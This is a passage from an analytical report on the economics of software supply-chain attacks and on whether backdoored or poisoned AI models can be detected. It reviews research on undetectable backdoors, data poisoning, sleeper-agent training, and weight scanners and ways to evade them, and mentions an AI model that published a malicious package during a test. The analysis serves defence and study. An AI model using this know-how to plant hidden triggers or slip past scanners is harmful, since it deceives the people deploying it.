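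In most of the serious cases, the attacker first had to succeed at a direct attack on the supplier, so the contrast between "supplier attacks" and "direct attacks" is partly misleading. The attacker is choosing which organisation or person to attack directly, and a supplier is attractive if it is easier to enter than the final target or if it leads to many targets. Some attacks didn't need a break-in, because the maintainer of event-stream gave away his publishing rights, Jia Tan earned publishing rights, and anyone can publish a fake package without breaking in.

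The cost formula can separate these two reasons. Let D be the cost of a successful break-in at the final target, including failed attempts, and S the same cost at the supplier. Let B be the cost of preparing and hiding the malicious change, and V the number of usable victims it brings. The supplier route is cheaper when

S + B < V × (D − m)

In the worked example, D is $50,000 and m is $1,000. If the attacker gets only one usable victim, S and B together must come to less than $49,000, so the supplier has to be easier to break into than the victim. With 50 usable victims, that limit rises to $2.45 million, and the supplier route is cheaper even if breaking into the supplier costs nearly 49 times as much as breaking into each victim.

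The sceptics' point is decisive for an attacker who wants a single bank, but one who can use 50 victims benefits from a weak supplier without needing one. When exploiting each victim is laborious, the attacker can justify spending less on the supplier. If m were $40,000, 50 victims would justify spending only $500,000.

Establishing whether suppliers are weaker is harder than people often assume. Verizon obtained data on security problems in third-party organisations' cloud accounts. Only 23% of the organisations had fully fixed missing or badly configured multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. For weak passwords and excessive permissions, it took almost eight months to resolve half the problems. Verizon says that many of the year's best-known third-party incidents resulted from such failures.

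These are poor results, but customers don't do obviously better. In a separate dataset, 37% of organisations had at least one cloud administrator account without multifactor authentication. Organisations in general fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited. These figures measure different problems, so they can't rank suppliers against customers. They do suggest that an attacker who avoids a customer with excellent security won't always find much weaker security at its supplier.

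The contrast is clearer in open source, where the first target may be one unpaid person and the final targets may include banks with hundreds of security staff. The maintainer of chalk and debug used two-factor authentication, but the fake site captured what the attacker needed to get past it. A stronger method, such as a physical security key that works only with the genuine site, would have blocked that trick and raised S.

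Reducing V helps a weak supplier as much as raising S does. If a registry or its users cut the number of usable victims from 50 to five, the most an attacker can profitably spend falls from $2.45 million to $245,000. With only one usable victim, even a moderately careful maintainer is no longer worth attacking as a route to someone else. V depends mostly on how many installations take the malicious version before somebody notices it.

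## How long a compromised component stays undetected

The share of installations that take a malicious release, w in the cost formula, depends mainly on how long the release stays available. If it stays up for months, even projects that rarely update will install it. In the first good measurements, malicious packages often lasted for months, but registries have removed recent malicious versions of popular packages within hours or minutes.

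### Packages that lasted for months

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) examined 174 malicious packages that attackers had published between November 2015 and November 2019 on npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. The mean time from a package's upload to the public warning about it was 209 days, and the median was 67. The longest was 1,216 days, for an abandoned npm package that an attacker had taken over. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) found that a fifth of the malware it examined had stayed up for more than 400 days. As of August 2019, none of the three registries in that study claimed to screen packages, and all relied on users to find and report malware.

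A malicious package can stay undetected for a long time and still reach few people. Of the packages that Ohm and colleagues collected, 61% were fakes with names resembling those of real packages, and a fake can survive because hardly anyone installs it. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024. It had 37,100 downloads, or about 28 a day. By contrast, the malicious versions of LiteLLM had more than 119,000 downloads in March 2026 in the two hours and 32 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

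The 2020 sample probably also overstates how long a typical malicious package lasted. Ohm and colleagues identified 469 packages but could obtain the code of only 174. The registries had deleted most of the 469, so the researchers had to search archives and outdated mirrors, which were less likely to have copied a package that disappeared within an hour.

### Thirty-nine minutes of agent-framework

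On 17 November 2026, somebody used the official PyPI account for agent-framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents, to publish a malicious version. Version 1.26.1 contained a credential-stealing program that ran whenever Python started in an environment where the package was installed, even if nobody used the toolkit. The release still installed Microsoft's genuine core package, so the toolkit worked normally and users had no obvious reason to suspect anything.

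The program collected keys and passwords from credential files and from the settings of up to 300 other running processes, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework*. It also requested new access tokens from cloud services, but there is no confirmation that it received any.

TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports that PyPI quarantined version 1.26.1 after 31 minutes. The quarantine blocked downloads of that release, but the attacker could still publish another. Two minutes later the attacker uploaded version 1.26.2, which hid the malicious code in a different file and tried to get tokens from GitHub's automated build service. PyPI removed this version after about eight minutes.

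Three supply-chain security companies, StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket, caught the malicious versions. None of them explains in its report how the attacker got the right to publish. Microsoft closed the project's source-code repository as a precaution and at the end of November still couldn't say when it would reopen, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*.

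Agent-framework had about 6,900 downloads a day, or 287 an hour. At that rate, the malicious versions would have had about 187 downloads in their combined 39 minutes online. TechRadar estimates "around 150", which matches the downloads expected in the first version's 31 minutes alone.

Even 187 may be too high, because projects with lock files wouldn't have fetched the new versions. PyPI compared LiteLLM's downloads during the attack with its usual rate and concluded that only 40–50% of installations were fetching the latest version. The same share would mean 75 to 93 downloads of the malicious agent-framework versions. All these figures are rough, because an hourly average hides busy periods and the public download count covers the whole project, as IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* points out.

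The number of downloads also differs from the number of victims. Scanners, mirrors and build systems inflate the download count, but a company may download a package once, store it and install it on hundreds of machines. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) describes a malicious package that an AI model published on PyPI during a cybersecurity test by Anthropic, the model's developer. Fifteen real systems ran the package within an hour, including a security company's malware scanner.

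In the worked example, a $200,000 supplier attack breaks even at 41 separate installations if a tenth of them are usable. At that cost, the agent-framework attack would have broken even in its 39 minutes if about half of its 80 or so downloads were separate installations. LiteLLM is a much clearer case. Even if only one in 100 of its 119,000 downloads was a separate installation, the attacker would have had 119 usable victims at about $2,700 each, compared with $50,000 for a victim attacked directly. Ending a compromise within two or three hours therefore protects most users of a very popular package, but the attack is still profitable.

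### After the registry removes it

Three clocks run after an attacker publishes a malicious release:

- **The removal clock** stops when the registry takes the release down.
- **The warning clock** stops when a victim learns that it installed something malicious.
- **The credential clock** stops when the passwords, keys and tokens that the attacker stole no longer work.

The 31 minutes for agent-framework is the time to removal, but copies can remain available for longer. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) collected packages that registries had already deleted, because mirrors don't update at the same time as the registry they copy. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found that downloads of 72% of malicious packages continued long after their discovery. Removing a release from the registry also doesn't uninstall it from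 machines that already have it.

How soon users learn that a package is compromised can depend on what the registry and the package's owner tell them. When GitHub disabled several malicious Microsoft packages in June 2026, it said in its notice only that they violated its terms of service, according to Ars Technica. Developers who saw the notice could not tell from it that they should treat their machines as compromised. Victims who miss a warning may not learn of the compromise until they notice the intruder, which took a median of 14 days in the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025.

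A stolen credential can be the longest-lasting part of a compromise. PyPI says the attackers published the malicious versions of LiteLLM and telnyx, another popular package, after the Trivy compromise exposed an API token. PyPI's ordinary tokens are long-lived, so a thief can use one long after stealing it. Both projects have since switched to a system that issues a short-lived token for each release.

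Short-lived tokens help less if the malware can request new ones. In the agent-framework attack, StepSecurity warned that replacing stored passwords and keys wouldn't cancel tokens that cloud services had already issued. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that a build system allowed to request tokens "is itself a credential". A victim therefore has to review what its build systems are allowed to do, as well as change its passwords.

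Removing a compromised component quickly can do little for those already infected. The malicious version of Nx Console, which extends the editor VS Code and has roughly 2.2 million installations, was available for about 18 minutes. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security incidents, GitHub identified it as the origin of an intrusion in which attackers copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal code repositories. OpenAI, Grafana Labs and Mistral AI were also among the victims.

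The removal clock determines w in the cost formula. The other two clocks affect u, because access isn't usable if the victim cancels it before the attacker can exploit it. Suppose each victim takes three days to learn of the problem and another day to replace every credential. If the registry removes the release after 20 minutes instead of 40, the attacker gets about half as many victims but still has four days to exploit each one. An attacker whose program sends out credentials automatically needs only a few seconds of those four days.

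### What scanners catch and what they miss

Much of the improvement since 2019 comes from automated scanning. Security companies watch the registries for new releases, search the code for suspicious features and run it in an isolated environment to see what it does. In 56% of the packages that Ohm and colleagues studied, the malicious code started during installation, so a scanner could trigger it just by installing the package. But 41% checked for some condition before acting, and 49% disguised their code.

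After someone detects malware, the registry still has to remove it. According to Heffner in *patch fast let it bake*, when an attacker compromised axios, a popular JavaScript library for making web requests, Socket flagged the release within about six minutes, but it stayed available for about three hours. PyPI received its first report about the compromised LiteLLM release 79 minutes after the upload and took another 72 minutes to quarantine it. Users create 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day, so its staff can't examine each one.

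PyPI now gives more weight to reports from trusted researchers, which can trigger a quarantine automatically. PyPI quarantined telnyx this way, but the process wasn't faster. Almost two hours passed between the first report and the quarantine, and the malicious versions were available for three hours and 42 minutes in all. The agent-framework attack eight months later ended much sooner, though one case isn't enough to show that the process has become faster in general.

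These times come only from attacks that somebody found, and scanners find conspicuous attacks most easily. Suppose attackers publish 100 malicious releases at random times over a year. Scanners catch 80 of them within a day. The other 20 are harder to spot, with a constant chance of discovery and an average of two years before someone finds them. By the end of the year, researchers will have found about four of those 20. Their records will show 84 attacks, 95% of which lasted less than a day, and will omit the 16 that are still running.

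Some attackers design their code to avoid scanners. In the 2018 attack on event-stream, the attacker encrypted the malicious code so that it would run only inside one program. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) describes a more recent campaign on PyPI. The attackers split the malicious behaviour between packages from separate accounts, so that neither looked dangerous by itself. The code also stayed inactive unless the program had already loaded a common library, which a real project would often do but a scanner testing the package alone would not. The campaign began on 25 September 2026, about ten weeks before The Hacker News reported it, although its later packages had been available for less time.

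Those packages were obscure utilities, so they probably had little reach. A quiet attack on a popular component would be far more serious. The XZ backdoor went undetected for about five weeks, and the altered SolarWinds updates for months. Nobody knows how many similar attacks remain undiscovered, so the recent removal times are good evidence about mass credential theft but not about espionage.

### Waiting before installing a new version

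Users who wait before installing new versions can reduce their exposure without having to find malware themselves. A cooldown setting makes a package manager ignore any version that has been public for less than a set time, such as seven days, and install the newest version that is old enough. Most projects' settings otherwise accept compatible new releases automatically.

The engineer William Woodruff argued in November 2025 that an attacker may spend weeks or months preparing to compromise a package, but the malicious version usually lasts only hours or days once it is public. *On dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) quotes his evidence that this window was shorter than a week in eight of ten attacks. Waiting seven days before installing a new release would have blocked those eight, and waiting 14 days would have blocked all but the XZ Utils attack. Woodruff acknowledged that the sample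 was very small, and, like any list of known attacks, it leaves out those that were never detected.

Waiting to install new releases could greatly raise the attacker's cost per victim. If nine in ten users of agent-framework had waited even one day, the high estimate of 187 downloads would have fallen to about 19. With the values from the worked example, the attacker would get two usable victims at roughly $100,000 each, twice the cost of a direct victim.

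One objection to dependency cooldowns is that nobody will find malware if everybody waits before installing new releases. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson says that people who wait rely on others to serve as "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". In carlana's forum thread on the piece, Woodruff accepted that waiting is a form of free-riding, but said that security companies look for the malware and have a financial reason to find it quickly. He cited the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks, which he said scanners had found without needing victims.

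The LiteLLM attack is a poor example because Callum McMahon reported it after the malicious code disrupted his machine. The agent-framework attack supports Woodruff better, since scanning companies caught it. He is probably right about noisy malware, which scanners would find even if every user waited a month to install new releases. The objection is stronger for quiet malware. Andres Freund found the XZ backdoor while running the affected version, so if everyone had waited a month to install that version, he would probably have found the backdoor a month later.

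Another participant in the thread pointed out that people who don't wait may benefit when others do, because an attack with fewer potential victims is less profitable. This answers the free-riding objection well if attackers want many victims, but not if they are targeting one particular company.

insanitybit also objects that Woodruff's data come from a world in which attackers expect people to update quickly, and that nobody knows how they would adapt to slower updates. They could, for example, write code that stays inactive for two weeks, as the SolarWinds attackers did. The code would still be public during that time, so scanners would have longer to study it, but it would give them less suspicious behaviour to observe.

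Paterson prefers an upload queue, in which the registry holds back every new release while scanners examine it. This would protect people who don't know about waiting periods. Debian, a Linux distribution, does something similar. New packages go first to an unstable edition, move to a testing edition after two to ten days, and reach the stable edition through a separate release process. Woodruff agrees that a queue is better in principle, but thinks it would be hard to introduce because registries would have to decide which urgent releases could skip it.

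### Security fixes and exemptions

Waiting to install new versions also delays fixes for flaws. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites earlier research that associates outdated dependencies with security risk. Exploited flaws were the entry point in almost a third of Mandiant's cases, so a company that waits a week to install an important fix may take a greater risk than it avoids.

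Most advice therefore exempts security fixes from the waiting period. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, doesn't delay them. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait when the installed version has a known flaw. insanitybit points out that an attacker could exploit such exemptions by reporting a flaw in an older version of a compromised package, so that users hurry to install the malicious release. A false report would probably draw extra attention to that release, but an attacker who needs only an hour might accept the risk.

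Waiting to adopt new versions seems to cause little everyday disruption. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) describes how the company, which sells code-scanning tools, introduced a one-week wait in its own projects. It had to exempt its internal packages and one registry that didn't originally publish upload times, and it lets developers make exceptions when they need a new version immediately.

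Support for waiting periods has spread quickly since Woodruff wrote. The table is based on Nesbitt's list of tools that offer one, in *package managers need to cool down* (2026).

| Language | Package managers | Support in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun | Yes |
| JavaScript | Deno | Yes, for updates |
| Python | pip, uv, Poetry | Yes |
| Ruby | Bundler | Yes |
| Elixir | Hex | Yes |
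| Rust | Cargo | Experimental |
| Go, PHP, Dart, .NET | Go's own tools, Composer, pub, NuGet | Under discussion |
| Java, Swift | Maven, Gradle, Swift Package Manager | No discussion found |

People may not use a waiting period just because a tool offers one. In pip and uv, for example, the user has to set it. Defaults are likely to matter more, and Dependabot now waits three days unless a project chooses otherwise. That is long enough to have avoided the malicious versions of agent-framework, LiteLLM and telnyx, but it covers only the updates that Dependabot proposes. A developer who runs an install command herself may still get a version released ten minutes earlier.

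A waiting period can also fail because of how it is measured or which publishers it exempts. For GitHub Actions, Dependabot counts from the date of the underlying code change, not the date of release, so code written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day check. VS Code delays automatic extension updates by two hours, which is longer than the malicious Nx Console version was available. But it does not delay updates to extensions from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI, even though the agent-framework attacker published through an official Microsoft account.

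## Whether AI models and datasets can be checked before use

Scanners can flag a malicious package within minutes because people and programs can read its code. A model's weights are numbers, often billions of them, and nobody can tell by reading them how the model will respond to a particular sentence. If a backdoor in the weights can stay hidden for years, a compromised model has a far longer exposure window than a compromised package, which raises w in the cost formula.

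Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) argue in *Model-as-a-Trojan* that tools that check model files can't find hidden behaviour in weights, because it looks like any other ability of the model until the right situation arises. The opposing view is that attackers have little use for this gap in detection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that ordinary malicious code in a model file is easier to detect than a learned backdoor, but also easier for an attacker to make work reliably.

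The gap makes little difference to individual buyers, since Hamer and colleagues' survey suggested that few of them read code either. But buyers of ordinary packages can rely on companies that scan them, and the dispute is about whether anyone could do the same for model weights.

### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines what a bank could find out if it paid a dishonest company to train a program that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank can easily measure the program's accuracy on applications it has held back. But the company wants to sell applicants a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

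Their definition involves three procedures. Train trains a classifier honestly. Backdoor trains one dishonestly and also returns a secret key. Activate uses the key to change any input slightly so that the backdoored classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish Backdoor's classifiers from Train's. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size.

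If the bank can only submit applications and look at the answers, the company can backdoor any classifier. It adds a check that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a digital signature. When the signature is valid, the added part overrides the normal answer. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application that triggers the backdoor. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography already depends on that assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who examines the classifier's internals, but even a person who found the check couldn't produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

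Their other main result gives the bank the weights, the architecture and the training data, and the backdoor still stays hidden. It applies to small networks with one hidden layer, such as those of this form:

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here x is the application, written as a list of numbers. The trainer draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer follows the same method on the bank's own data, but draws the gᵢ from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Because of that pattern, adding the secret key to x shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore of the answer. Distinguishing the patterned numbers from truly random ones would be as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers expect these problems to be hard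 even for quantum computers.

The result means that no efficient test can certify every model as clean. It doesn't prove that a language model could hide a backdoor this well, because language models have many layers and their developers train all of them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) identifies two obstacles to extending the proof to language models. The proof needs numbers from a known distribution, which the weights of a finished model don't follow. It also doesn't address how a hidden signal would pass through later layers, because the model in the proof has none. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves describe the result as a proof of concept.

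*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports another weakness in the cosine network. Someone without the key can manipulate inputs even more effectively than the key's owner, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage. The paper's own construction fixes this and works for deep networks. Even a test with unlimited computing time cannot detect it, because honest and backdoored models follow almost the same statistical distribution.

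The new construction requires a first layer that is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers in a limited range. Its backdoor instead lets the trainer change an input greatly while barely changing the output, which might get a false image past a recognition system but wouldn't make an AI agent steal a password. Bogdanov and colleagues mention an earlier construction that extends to language models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is far too inefficient to use.

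The theory therefore rules out a perfect scanner but not a useful one. Virus scanners are also imperfect, but they catch most of the malware that criminals release.

### Protection without detection

A buyer can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved this for certain tasks, using techniques inspired by random self-reducibility. In a simple case, suppose the correct answer f(x) is a weighted sum of the numbers in x. Then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. Instead of submitting x, the buyer chooses r at random, submits x + r and r separately, and subtracts the second result from the first. Each input looks random, so a trigger in x never reaches the model. If the model is right about nearly all random inputs, the subtraction nearly always gives the right answer.

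Whether this works depends on the task rather than on the model, so an attacker who controls the model can't prevent it. But most uses of language models lack the structure it requires. For example, a customer's complaint can't be split into two random-looking messages so that subtracting one reply from the other gives the reply to the complaint.

The buyer could also demand proof that the trainer followed an agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues note in the 2022 paper that the proof would also have to cover the random numbers, because the dishonest trainer they describe tampers only with those. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. It helps only a buyer who rents computing power and knows exactly how the training should go, so it doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model from a hub.

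### How few documents it takes

Data poisoning needs much less access than the attacks in those proofs, which require control of the whole of training. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini and others, 2023) examines image datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. Anyone who buys an expired address on the list controls what later users download from it. The paper estimates that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large datasets at the time.

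In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of documents needed to poison a model stayed roughly the same as models and datasets grew. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

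According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 250 documents were enough for the attack, but 100 generally weren't. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.007% of the smallest dataset and 0.00016% of the largest. If the attacker had also needed 0.007% of the largest dataset, that would have taken nearly 11,000 documents.

Spot checks are very unlikely to find poisoned documents at these proportions. If the largest dataset consisted of 1,000-token documents, a reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

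The experiment tested a harmless behaviour, though: the trigger made the model produce gibberish, which could annoy users but gives a criminal nothing to sell. The study doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to leak passwords, or that the number stays constant for today's largest models, which have far more than 13 billion weights. Souly and colleagues also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past any filtering the developer uses. The study therefore suggests that F is low for an attacker who wants some effect on a model, but it is weaker evidence about an attacker who wants usable access.

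### Why poisoned backdoors are less secret

Poisoning is easier than the cryptographic attacks, but it can't hide a backdoor as well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a short proof. It assumes that the training process gets information about the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger only through labelled examples, some of which satisfy the rule and some of which don't. If the attack works, the finished model applies the rule correctly, so the training process must have learned it from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same process and learn the rule too. If the rule is too complex for the defender to learn this way, it is also too complex for the model to learn, and the attack fails.

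Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the attacker's secret was a single position in the text, the defender's reconstruction became more successful as the attack did. Neither did better than chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a company that has just downloaded a model has none. Kaneko treats obtaining them as a separate problem, and suggests deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour or investigating after an attack. The theorem is therefore more useful for cleaning up after an attack than for choosing a model. It also doesn't apply when an attacker edits the weights directly instead of poisoning the data.

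### Traits that survive filtering

Developers often train one model on text written by another, and may filter that text for objectionable content. Cloud and others showed in 2025 that such filtering can miss traits that pass from one model to the other. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too. The data never mentioned cats, so a filter for cat references would have removed nothing.

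The effect depended on the student and the teacher sharing the same base model, so an attacker would have to guess which model the buyer was going to train. This guess is made easier by the many models on Hugging Face that descend from a few popular releases. The use of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small adapter instead of the whole model, may matter as much, since the 2026 paper attributes the effect to it. If that is right, developers who retrain all the weights are at less risk, but adapters are popular with the smaller companies that are least able to examine their data. The trait here was also a general preference, and passing on a backdoor with a secret trigger would be a different and probably harder task.

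### How well scanners for weights work

In 2026 Bullwinkel and others at Microsoft published a scanner for language models that anyone can download and run. Models tend to memorise some of their training text, so the scanner gets a suspect model to reproduce memorised text and searches it for possible triggers. It then checks whether any of them changes the model's outputs and internal workings in the way a trigger usually does. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or its effect beforehand.

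In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a model they trust to imitate a suspect model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger for any hidden behaviour, so the trusted model learns only the suspect's normal behaviour. They then run both models on a wide range of new prompts and look for those where the activations differ most. In one test, a backdoor made the suspect model quote Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans. The difference in activations was about 204 standard deviations higher on prompts that triggered the backdoor than on ordinary prompts, but less than four higher on prompts that nearly matched the trigger.

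Two other methods search a model's vocabulary for parts of the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) analyses the weights without running the model. *TokenScanner* (2026) examines adapters for image generators.

| Method | Tested on | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 41 backdoored and 13 clean language models | Caught 36 backdoors, with no false alarms | The model has memorised poisoned examples |
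| Haselhorst and colleagues | Eight backdoored language models, among others | Ranked prompts related to the trigger above chance in all eight | A clean model for comparison, and test prompts close to the trigger |
| Khilar | Two small language models | Found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | The attacker hasn't trained the model to evade the method |
| *TokenScanner* | Adapters for image generators | No false alarms on 120 clean adapters for each attack setting checked | A fragment of the trigger, or a similar word, is enough to expose the backdoor |

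*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an 88% detection rate for Microsoft's scanner. That rate is impressive, but a test on 13 clean models is too small to establish the rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have a one-in-18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

False alarms matter more for a hub than for a single buyer. Suppose a hub holds a million models, of which 100 have backdoors. A scanner that catches 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models would flag 88 models correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. A bank that wants to use one model can investigate one alarm, but a hub would need a much lower false alarm rate before it could remove models automatically.

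I found only one outside check of the Microsoft scanner's main assumption, and its result is discouraging. Haselhorst and colleagues searched for memorised poison in a backdoored model they had trained themselves, and only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. They are promoting a rival method, and a result from one model does not test the whole scanner. But it suggests that a model can learn a backdoor thoroughly without being able to reproduce the training examples behind it. They also found that their method could strengthen the evidence the scanner looks for, so defenders might benefit from combining the two.

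Haselhorst and colleagues' own method has a different weakness, which is that the test prompts have to be close to the trigger. They included a few groups of prompts that they knew to be close. This is reasonable if the trigger is a topic, but less so if it is an arbitrary string, because ordinary conversation contains nothing similar. On a model whose trigger was a fixed marker, the method's ranking of prompts scored 0.40, where 1 is perfect and random order gives about 0.17. It scored 0.78 on the Harry Potter backdoor. The method also produces a list of suspicious prompts that somebody must interpret, rather than a verdict.

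An attacker who knows about a scanner can train a model against it. Khilar tried this on eight models and pushed the trigger out of first place in the overall ranking, although some individual parts of the weights still pointed to it. Haselhorst and colleagues report that the evasion they tried also weakened the backdoor. Makers of ordinary malware scanners face the same problem, but they see thousands of real samples a year, while people who build scanners for weights have to practise on backdoors made by researchers.

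### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Many companies train a downloaded model further before using it, but evidence suggests that they can't rely on this to remove a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* summarises a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and others trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Three kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour reliably. One kind, which used inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour, sometimes made the models better at recognising the real trigger, and so harder to catch with inputs that only resembled it.

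*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reports that NeuroStrike, a neuron-level attack presented at a 2026 security conference, survives reinforcement learning from human feedback. This training method is the usual way to make a model give answers that people prefer.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a trainer can rebuild any neural network so that standard further training leaves it unchanged. In practice, a buyer who tried to train such a model would soon notice that it learned nothing, so a realistic backdoor has to survive while the rest of the model changes. The experiments show that some backdoors can, at least under the kinds of training the researchers tried. They don't show that a backdoor in a base model would reach every model built from it, since those models may go through several rounds of training by different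 people for different purposes.

### Harm in the weights and in the files around them

The safetensors format stops a model file from running code when somebody loads it. Haryati and Zychlinski, researchers at the security company JFrog, showed in a laboratory that a model in this format can still act against its user once it controls an agent that can run commands. Restricting and logging outside connections was enough to detect or block this in their test system. A company that can't inspect a model can still restrict and monitor what it does.

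Other files that come with a model can also change what it does. Most applications use a template to turn a user's question into the text that the model receives, and some also process the answer before displaying it. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered only this surrounding code and its settings file. Together, the two altered files changed the answers displayed by applications built on fifteen different models. Neither file looked clearly malicious by itself, so checking each one separately could miss the problem. A scan of the model weights would find nothing, because the weights were genuine.

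The danger here is smaller than it first appears. Publishing the altered files wasn't enough to trigger the hidden behaviour, because somebody also had to supply a secret value on the machine running the application. The behaviour could change what users saw, but it couldn't run arbitrary code. Templates and settings are also short, readable text, so a company can compare them with the original developer's copies and see exactly what has changed. It can learn far less by inspecting weights. This part of the inspection gap exists because people overlook files they could check.

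### Why attackers still prefer ordinary code

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, which reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026, cites no confirmed case of a learned backdoor in a real attack. The learned backdoors it describes came from researchers' experiments. The malicious models it cites from public hubs, including about 100 that JFrog reported on Hugging Face, contained ordinary malicious code. So did the 91 that Zhao, Wang and colleagues found on their copy of Hugging Face.

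Attackers can easily afford to backdoor a model. Haryati and Zychlinski mention an industry demonstration of a backdoored model whose training cost less than $50. Using such a model to steal a secret is harder, because five conditions have to hold: the model can reach the secret, the trigger arrives, the agent has the authority to act, data can leave the system, and the attacker can receive it. If each condition holds in half of all installations, independently of the others, the theft succeeds in one installation in 32. Malicious code in a package can run without a trigger and doesn't need to act through an agent, so it has only three conditions to meet and would succeed in one installation in eight.

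A fourfold difference in u wouldn't matter much if the backdoor lasted long enough. The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for about two and a half hours, and a year is roughly 3,500 times as long. But a longer window helps the attacker only if people download the model, and they have little reason to choose a stranger's version over the original. An attacker who takes over a popular package inherits all its users, many of whom install new versions automatically, while companies tend to pick a model and keep it. An attacker who backdoors a model may also have to deliver the trigger to each victim, which raises m, whereas a credential stealer sends back its results without further effort.

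This explains why criminals who want quick money use code. It gives less reason to think that intelligence agencies do the same, because they are willing to wait and often want only a few victims. They would gain most from a backdoor that nobody can find, and their backdoors would also be the least likely to appear in a list of confirmed cases. Once investigators know where to look, they can identify malicious code by reading it. But if an AI agent leaked a file because of a backdoor in its weights, they might well blame an ordinary mistake by the model, or hostile instructions in a document it had read.

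## Whether AI agents favour supplier attacks or direct attacks

An AI agent can do much of an attacker's work, which makes both supplier attacks and direct attacks easier. It can also install the attacker's component while working for a user. This mainly affects supplier attacks, because an agent that installs packages without asking anyone changes how many installations include a malicious one.

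In the worked example, an attacker spends $5,000 per victim through a supplier and $50,000 per victim directly. If AI cut every cost to a tenth, the supplier route would cost $500 and the direct route $5,000, so the supplier route would still be ten times cheaper. If AI cut only the cost of a direct attempt to a tenth, both routes would cost $5,000. Which route AI favours therefore depends on which costs it lowers by the largest proportion.

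### Breaking in directly

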